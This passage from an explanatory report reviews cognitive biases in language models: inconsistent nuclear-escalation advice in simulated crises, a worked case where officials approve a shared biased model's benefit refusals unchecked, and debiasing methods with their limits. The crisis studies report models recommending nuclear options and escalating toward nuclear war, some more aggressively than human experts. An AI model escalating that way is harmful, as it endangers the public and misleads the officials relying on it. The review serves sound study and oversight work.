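Adding two sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased this share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. A threat to survival is a new fact that could justify a different answer, so this isn't strictly a framing effect.

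The models' answers also varied when the scenario stayed the same. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. An official who asks the same question twice may get opposite recommendations.

How similar the models were depended on the question. In crises, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their recommendations. On whether a state should try to acquire nuclear weapons, no pair differed significantly, and nearly all answers were no. Even in crises, seven of the eight models shared a tendency to choose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines, so different advice may be appropriate.

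Such differences between countries also vary across studies. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that older models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. In Jensen and colleagues' results, the United States had the lowest average rate of nuclear options. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so neither result shows a fixed preference.

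In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2's highest escalation level in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 450 means the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. The deadlines came with different stories, which may explain some of the difference. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

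These results contrast with the models' preference for inaction in moral dilemmas, which is a reason not to expect models to be generally cautious or generally aggressive. A game that somebody has to win may also encourage more escalation than a real crisis does.

Earlier work also found escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation of a 14-day crisis in which all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same scenarios, so their studies can't show whether models are more aggressive than officials. Payne cites one study, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), that did compare models with people. In a fictional US-China crisis, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was presented. Those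 models are now old, and none of these studies tested whether officials would follow the models' advice.

### When people keep formal authority

There may be a long period in which models do most of the work while people still sign the decisions. One argument holds that this period has a risk of its own, because the signature suggests a check that hardly takes place. Some of its steps rest on measurements and others don't:

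| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The same few models serve many institutions | Assumption, which none of the studies here measured |
| Different models make the same mistakes | Measured on exam questions, résumés and judging tasks |
| Shared errors don't cancel out | Follows from the formula |
| Officials approve recommendations without checking them | Argument, supported by experiments in which individuals often followed wrong advice |
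| Nobody notices the pattern in time | Argument |

Suppose 100 benefits offices use the same model, and a bias in it raises the share of refused claims from 20% to 23%. In each office, one official approves 50 recommendations a week. Over four weeks, the official sees 200 claims. The standard error of the refusal rate for that many claims is √(0.2 · 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, so an increase of 3 points looks like chance.

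The official would need to see about 700 claims, or 14 weeks of work, before the increase exceeded two standard errors. By then the 100 offices would have decided about 70,000 claims and wrongly refused about 2,100 of them. Comparing offices wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would all refuse about 23% of claims. If the officials had decided for themselves and their biases were scattered, an unusually strict office would stand out.

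When a model does the work but an official keeps formal authority, each refusal carries the official's name, so a complaint may lead to a review of that official's decision rather than of the model. The agency might test the model as it would any other automated system if the model also had formal authority, and people would at least read the claims if they did all the work themselves. This part of the argument is plausible, but it concerns how institutions behave, which experiments on models can't confirm.

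In the same example, sharing a model can also make bias easier to detect and correct. If the offices pool their records, they have 5,000 claims after one week, and the standard error falls to less than 0.6 points, so an increase of 3 points is unmistakable. An operator can also test a model before using it by giving it two versions of the same claim, whereas a person would remember the first version. Once the operator finds a bias, one update can correct it in every office, while retraining 100 officials takes longer and works unevenly.

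How much such a correction helps depends on the kind of error. In the flood example, subtracting a known bias of 5 from every estimate reduces the expected squared error from 26 to 1 if the remaining errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.6, the same correction only reduces it from 85.4 to 60.4. The error that is left changes direction from one flood to the next, so no fixed adjustment can remove it.

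Testing also finds only the biases someone thought to look for. Ordinary yes–no questions did not reveal GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for approval, and a test of single agents would not have revealed the preference in the naming game. An update can also introduce a new bias in every office on the same day. Central correction is therefore an advantage only if someone can access the pooled records, compares them with those from before each update and has the authority to reverse the update.

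## What reduces the biases, and should all of them be removed?

No tested remedy reduces every bias, and several make some biases worse. Longer reasoning has not reliably helped on questions of judgement, and warnings reduce only some biases. A simple check is to ask the same question in two wordings, which catches answers that depend on the wording but misses errors that both answers share. Some biases are also useful, and removing others means taking sides in a dispute about values.

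### Does longer reasoning help?

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick intuition, which deliberate thought can override. If the same were true of models, more reasoning should reduce their bias. Kraishan tested this with 30 benchmark items, five for each of six biases. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba answered each version of an item ten times per setting.

The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The limits said little about how much the models actually reasoned. These are the average numbers of reasoning tokens they used:

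| Model | Limit 0 | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude both kept to the reasoning limits and did clearly more reasoning as they rose. GPT-5.1's reasoning was in effect either on or off, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept reasoning even at a limit of 0 and often exceeded the limit of 1,024. Kraishan therefore compared DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 with related models that don't reason, and Claude and GPT-5.1 with versions that had reasoning switched off.

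The reasoning models were not reliably less biased. Their bias scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157). They were higher in all four families, but slightly less consistent answers could also produce this gap. The size of Claude's bias did not change between no reasoning and several hundred tokens of reasoning.

These results seem to contradict the SynAnchors experiment, in which reasoning models were less anchored than other models. But that experiment compared models that differed in many other ways, and its questions mostly had factual answers. Kraishan notes that Knipper and colleagues found two reasoning models more resistant to framing, but with no comparable improvement on other biases. Reasoning may help mainly with questions that involve calculation, and a question about a marketing budget involves little.

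The experiment covers only modest amounts of reasoning, up to about 3,400 tokens per answer, and models that newer ones have since replaced. It can't show what a current model would do with much longer reasoning.

### What five items per bias can support

Kraishan's scores for each bias, averaged over models and settings, were:

| Bias | Mean score | 95% confidence interval | p, corrected for six tests |
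|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 |
| Framing effect | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing plan because of what one has already put in) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | .256 |
| Availability heuristic | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | .256 |

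Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. The framing effect was reliably reversed, unless its sign is due to the order of subtraction. Escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion had negative scores in all seven models, but these are not seven independent tests of each bias because the models all answered the same five questions.

With five items, a mean score differs significantly from zero only if it exceeds 2.78 standard errors, which is 1.24 times the standard deviation of the item scores (2.78/√5). With 30 items, 0.37 standard deviations would be enough. Five items can therefore establish an effect that is large and similar in every scenario, as anchoring was here, but can't establish a moderate one or show that a bias is absent.

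The same limit affects the one remedy that lowered anchoring. Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items and in five of the seven models, but the result was not quite significant (p = .057). A test that counted only the direction of each item's change could not have reached significance either, because even if the instruction had no effect, all five items would move the same way with probability 2 · (½)⁵ = 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Ten items with the same average and spread would have given a clear result.

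Even if the effect is real, it is small. The average reduction of 0.015 would lower the anchoring score from 0.163 to about 0.148.

### Remedies compared

Other remedies intervene at different points, from the wording of the prompt to the model's internal values:

| Remedy | What it changes | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The prompt | A sentence or a short text | Someone must know which bias to expect, and a warning can backfire |
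| Rewriting the request | The question the model answers | At least one more call | Several biases at once |
| Several estimates | The format of the answer | A longer answer | Helps some models and harms others |
| Activation steering | The model's internal values | Access to those values | Can damage other abilities |
| Discussion between agents | The procedure | Many more calls | The agents may share the same errors |

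### Warnings and self-correction

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested two simple instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had to pick the better of two texts. In one test, the prompt claimed that 80% of people preferred a particular text, and a second run made the same claim about the other. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model followed the supposed majority both times:

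| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Give reasons for the answer | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Be aware of this bias, with its name | 26.0% | 14.2% |
| Answer as most people would | 95.5% | 25.5% |

The last instruction comes from research on online workers, where it is meant to reduce bias, but here following it meant doing what the test counts as an error. Naming the bias worked much better, but it did not reduce order effects in GPT-4. When the two texts were swapped, GPT-4 gave contradictory answers on about 15% of pairs, with or without the warning. Sumita and colleagues point out that the method also requires someone to know in advance which bias will occur.

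In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid writing separate instructions for each bias. Their system, BiasBuster, includes 13,465 test prompts and a method called self-help, in which the model rewrites a biased prompt before answering it. In the marketing budget example, a good rewrite would delete the question about 87%. They report that self-help reduced biased answers.

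*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) criticises self-help for rewriting the prompt without first diagnosing the bias. It also reports that existing methods work well on one bias but struggle when a prompt contains several. In its own method, the model checks the prompt for bias, analyses any it finds, rewrites the prompt, and repeats these steps. Whenever a model rewrites a prompt, it may delete something useful. For example, a colleague's opinion in a medical file may bias the decision, but it may also be the best evidence in the file.

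A follow-up question can prompt a model to criticise its own answer without anyone first having to identify the bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) takes such a question from research on human decisions and reports that GPT-4o could recognise omission bias in what it had written. But Gemma gave up right answers too readily when an adviser disagreed, so a prompt that invites doubt may have the same effect. A fair test has to count the right answers the model abandons as well as the wrong ones it corrects.

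Warnings have also backfired. In the CogBias experiments, Huang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to set bias aside. The results depended on the kind of bias:

| Kind of bias | Change with the instruction |
|---|---|
| Preferring the first option in a list | 40.5% improvement |
| Stereotyped guesses | 5.9% improvement |
| Choices that depend on how information is presented | 1.1% deterioration |
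| Anchoring, base-rate neglect and other errors of judgement | 4.4% deterioration |

Bini and colleagues saw a similar split. One sentence about being a rational investor helped slightly, but a long account of human errors did harm. A model can easily follow an instruction to ignore an option's position, but an instruction to judge objectively doesn't tell it what the right answer is.

### Warnings that restore accuracy

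More recently, Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues (2026) reported better results in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They added a sentence favouring the wrong answer to 937 yes–no questions. The sentence gave the user's opinion, cited a recent news article or claimed that everyone else agreed. Five models, including GPT-4o, became less accurate, and the user's opinion had the largest effect. Accuracy fell more when the sentence came in a second message, after the model had already answered.

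The researchers then had Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ identify the type of bias in each prompt. They measured its success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. QwQ scored 1.00 for claims about everyone else and 0.91 for the news article, but only 0.12 for the user's opinion. The user's opinion, the most harmful kind of hint, was the hardest to detect because QwQ often classified prompts containing it as unbiased.

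Finally, QwQ wrote a warning for each biased prompt. With the warnings, average accuracy recovered, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better than on the original questions. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues attribute this to more careful reasoning.

The design allows a simpler explanation, which is that a warning against the hint points to the right answer. Each hint was wrong and each question had only two answers, so a model that did the opposite of every hint would have scored 100%. To test whether warnings improve judgement, an experiment would need to include correct hints, because a model that rejects good advice after a warning has acquired a different bias. It would also need to add warnings to prompts with no hint.

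### Asking for several estimates

The average of two guesses by the same person can be more accurate than either guess. Jhang tested a version of this for models in five experiments, on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the conjunction error and default options. The model gives five estimates instead of one, with weights that add up to 1. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the 2% it gave when asked for a single number.

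Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, some about the biases themselves and others about the effect of the format. In eleven of them, an effect passed all the checks. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as important, and it was harmful. When the prompt said that an event had happened, asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates of how likely it was raised the model's error by about 10 percentage points. The same format lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

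The format can also make a model respond less to good information. Advice from someone who had looked into the case moved gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash less with five estimates than with one. A remedy that makes a model less responsive to everything will lower its anchoring score without improving its decisions.

A person's second guess helps because it is partly independent of the first, especially after some time has passed. When a model gives five estimates in a single reply, each can depend on the ones before it. In a small pilot on probability problems, GPT-4o mini's average error was 10.9 points with one estimate and 19.3 with five. The error fell to 7.3 when the model had to commit to one estimate before listing five in ascending order. The pilot used just four problems per format, so these results only justify testing the order of the steps properly.

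### Changing the model's internal values

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias without relying on the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded them for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged the use of a rule of thumb. Subtracting the average for the discouraging prompts from the average for the encouraging ones gives a list of differences, *v*. While the model answers a question, activation steering changes its activations *h* to

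h′ = h − α · v

where *α* sets the strength. If a particular number averages 3 in the encouraging prompts and 1 in the discouraging ones, its entry in *v* is 2, and an *α* of 0.5 lowers it by 1.

Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Llama's average score on 25 tests of other abilities fell by less than 1 percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19 points after steering against errors of judgement such as anchoring, by about 11 after steering against effects of presentation, and by about 1 or less after steering against stereotypes or a preference for the first option.

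Random directions reduced bias almost as well as the calculated ones, which were only 1.6% better. Directions calculated for one kind of bias also worked about equally well on the others. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction, which makes its answers depend less on anything in the prompt. The researchers also picked the best of 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model and kind of bias, and a combination chosen this way tends to do worse on new questions.

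This method requires access to a model's activations, so the developer of a commercial model could use it, but a hospital that uses the model over the internet can't.

### Agents that discuss a diagnosis

Hospitals use second opinions and case discussions to catch errors. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated such a discussion with copies of GPT-4 Turbo. One copy played a junior doctor who made the first diagnosis, another played a colleague who argued against it, and a third took notes. In the most successful version, a fourth copy played a senior doctor who looked for cognitive biases. The team used 16 real cases in which bias had led to a wrong diagnosis, and ran each case five times.

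| | First diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 0% | 64% |
| Four agents, with a specialist | 0% | 69% |
| Four agents, with a senior doctor looking for biases | 0% | 76% |
| Three human doctors working alone | 27% | 48% |

The rise from 0% to 76% exaggerates what the discussion achieved. Ke and colleagues had instructed the first agent to make swift assumptions, which helps explain why it was never right. A case also counted as solved in the final figure if either of the agents' top two diagnoses was correct. A fairer baseline would be GPT-4 Turbo alone, without that instruction and with two diagnoses allowed. The human doctors didn't discuss the cases, so the comparison with them doesn't show that agents discuss better than people do.

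The choice of cases also favours the method. In all 16, the obvious diagnosis was wrong, so arguing against it could only help. Suppose the first diagnosis in an ordinary clinic is right in 90% of cases, and discussion corrects 76% of the wrong ones. That adds 7.6 percentage points to accuracy. If discussion also overturns more than 7.6 / 90 = 8.4% of the right diagnoses, accuracy falls overall.

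All the agents were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, so even long discussion may not correct an error that comes from its training. Different models' errors are also correlated, which limits how much using a mix of them helps.

### A check with two wordings

An operator can protect a decision from some biases without removing them from the model, by asking the question in two equivalent wordings and referring the case to a person if the answers conflict.

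Suppose an insurer asks a model "Should we pay this claim?" and, in a separate conversation, "Should we refuse this claim?" The conversations have to be separate because a model tends to stick to its first answer when that answer is in the conversation. The insurer writes the two questions once as templates, and a person confirms that they contain the same facts. If the answers imply the same decision, the insurer acts on it. If they don't, an employee judges the claim, preferably before seeing either answer.

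| Tendency of the model | "Pay?" | "Refuse?" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds this claim valid | Yes | No | Paid |
| Favours the word "no" | No | No | Referred |
| Favours whatever the question proposes | Yes | Yes | Referred |
| Favours refusal whatever the evidence | No | Yes | Refused, and the check misses the error |

As the last row shows, the check's main limit is that it detects only errors that change with the wording. It misses the effect of an irrelevant number in the file, because both prompts include the file, and it can't detect a missing document.

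Suppose that among 1,000 claims the wording decides the model's answer in 100, and the model is wrong under both wordings in another 60. With a single wording, the insurer gets the 60 and about half of the 100 wrong, or about 110 errors. With the check, staff review the 100, and 60 errors remain. If an error costs €200 and a review €20, as in the earlier example, the check reduces the total cost from about €22,000 to €14,000.

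When two yes–no answers conflict, exactly one is wrong. If the usual wording produces the wrong answer as often as the other wording does, and the reviewer is always right, sending the conflict to the reviewer prevents half an error on average. Ignoring the price of the second call, the check is therefore worthwhile if a review costs less than half as much as an error.

The same method works for statistics worded as survival or mortality, but a single pair of answers can miss a strong effect. At the rates of surgery in Wang and Redelmeier's study, 75% under one wording and 12% under the other, two otherwise independent answers for a patient conflict with probability

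0.75 · 0.88 + 0.25 · 0.12 = 69%

The other 31% of patients pass the check because the answers happen to agree. If the hospital asked three times in each wording and referred every patient whose six answers didn't all agree, it would send almost 99% of all patients to a doctor. The hospital could conclude from that rate that it shouldn't delegate this decision to the model.

When the model chooses between two options, the second version can reverse their order. In CogBias, the choice between two texts depended on their order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. The check would refer the same shares of cases, so it would save little work with Qwen. Some conflicts come from chance rather than bias, and running the same version twice shows how many.

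Individual users can do something similar. A guide from the University of Southern California Libraries suggests asking a model for the risks after it has listed the benefits, and then asking which parts of its answer changed only because of the wording. It is safer for users to compare the two answers themselves than to rely on the model's explanation, which is also generated text.

### Are some biases worth keeping?

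Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026) that attempts to remove biases rest on two doubtful assumptions, one of which is that biases do no good. People rely on rules of thumb that work well in many situations, so an apparent error in a test may be a sensible adaptation to ordinary life.

An example with numbers shows how this can be true. Suppose repair costs average €2,000 and typically differ from that average by €400, while a model's estimates from the claim files are typically off by €600. If the model moves each estimate halfway towards €2,000, its typical error falls to

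√(0.25 · 600² + 0.25 · 400²) ≈ €361

The best weighting of the two numbers gives a typical error of €333, so simply moving halfway achieves most of the gain. But if the model moves halfway towards a random number that is typically €2,000 away from the true cost, its typical error rises from €600 to about €1,044. Removing this adjustment would make the model's estimates less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second.

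The other assumption is that a model without biases would be neutral. Dentella and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians if it stays on course and one if it turns. A car biased towards inaction stays on course, which isn't neutral, but programming it to turn isn't neutral either, because that follows a moral view many people reject. Whoever corrects the bias has to choose an outcome, and people from different cultures or in different circumstances may prefer different ones.

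Developers can try to remove all cognitive biases from a model, or keep those that work well in practice. Keeping some requires somebody to decide what "working well" means, and that decision reflects the interests of some people more than others.

The philosopher David Thorstad takes a position between these two. In a summary published by Vanderbilt University's Robert Penn Warren Center, he describes "cautious optimism" about models, because some alleged biases turn out to be nonexistent, badly defined or desirable. He is also willing to accept that other biases are real and harmful, an attitude he calls anti-Panglossian after Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believes that everything is for the best.

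The experiments on models offer examples for both halves of his view. A test has a badly defined norm if it counts guessing that the person in overalls is the electrician as bias. Moving an estimate towards a figure from an atlas is desirable. But answering "no" to both "Should she stay?" and "Should she leave?" is a real fault, and it can't be defended as a useful rule of thumb.

### How far does consistency reach?

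The natural reply to Dentella and colleagues is that a decision should not depend on irrelevant wording. If two patients have the same disease and the same prospects, one should not get surgery just because her record gives survival rates rather than mortality rates. We can say this without knowing whether surgery is the right choice. The same argument applies to the order of options, the word "no" and a random number in the prompt.

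Dentella and colleagues extend their criticism to yes–no bias, but they are only partly right about it. Requiring consistency rules out contradictory answers without anyone having to choose between moral views, but it doesn't determine which consistent answer to give. An insurer could remove its model's yes–no bias by making it refuse every claim, and the model would then always pass the check with two wordings. Deciding claims correctly still requires a standard, such as the terms of the policy.

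A difference in wording is irrelevant only if both versions give the reader the same information, and two versions can state the same numbers without doing so. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive, rather than that 10% die, may mean that this rate is good compared with the alternatives, and Dentella and colleagues suggest that doctors choose their wording in this way. A patient who hears it as encouragement has learned something that the number alone doesn't convey. If a form prints the same phrase for every treatment, the wording doesn't tell the patient how the treatments compare.

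Consistency can't settle disputes about omission bias, because causing a death and allowing one are different facts rather than two descriptions of the same fact. It doesn't settle attitudes to risk either. Kraishan suggests that the newer models' reversed loss aversion may come from training to choose the highest average gain. Such a model would prefer a 50% chance of €110,000 to a certain €50,000. Someone who needs the €50,000 to retire can reasonably refuse that gamble, and refusing is consistent with expected utility theory. Training a model out of loss aversion may replace a human bias with an attitude to risk that its users don't share.

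Whether a bias should be removed also depends on what the model is used for. A company that uses a model to predict how customers will react to a price needs it to reproduce the customers' biases, but a model that sets the price should ignore an irrelevant anchor.

For the contested biases, the operator has to choose a rule and can do so openly. A hospital might tell its model to recommend the treatment with the higher five-year survival rate. Some patients will care more about the next few months or about avoiding an operation. A written rule at least gives them and their doctors something specific to object to.
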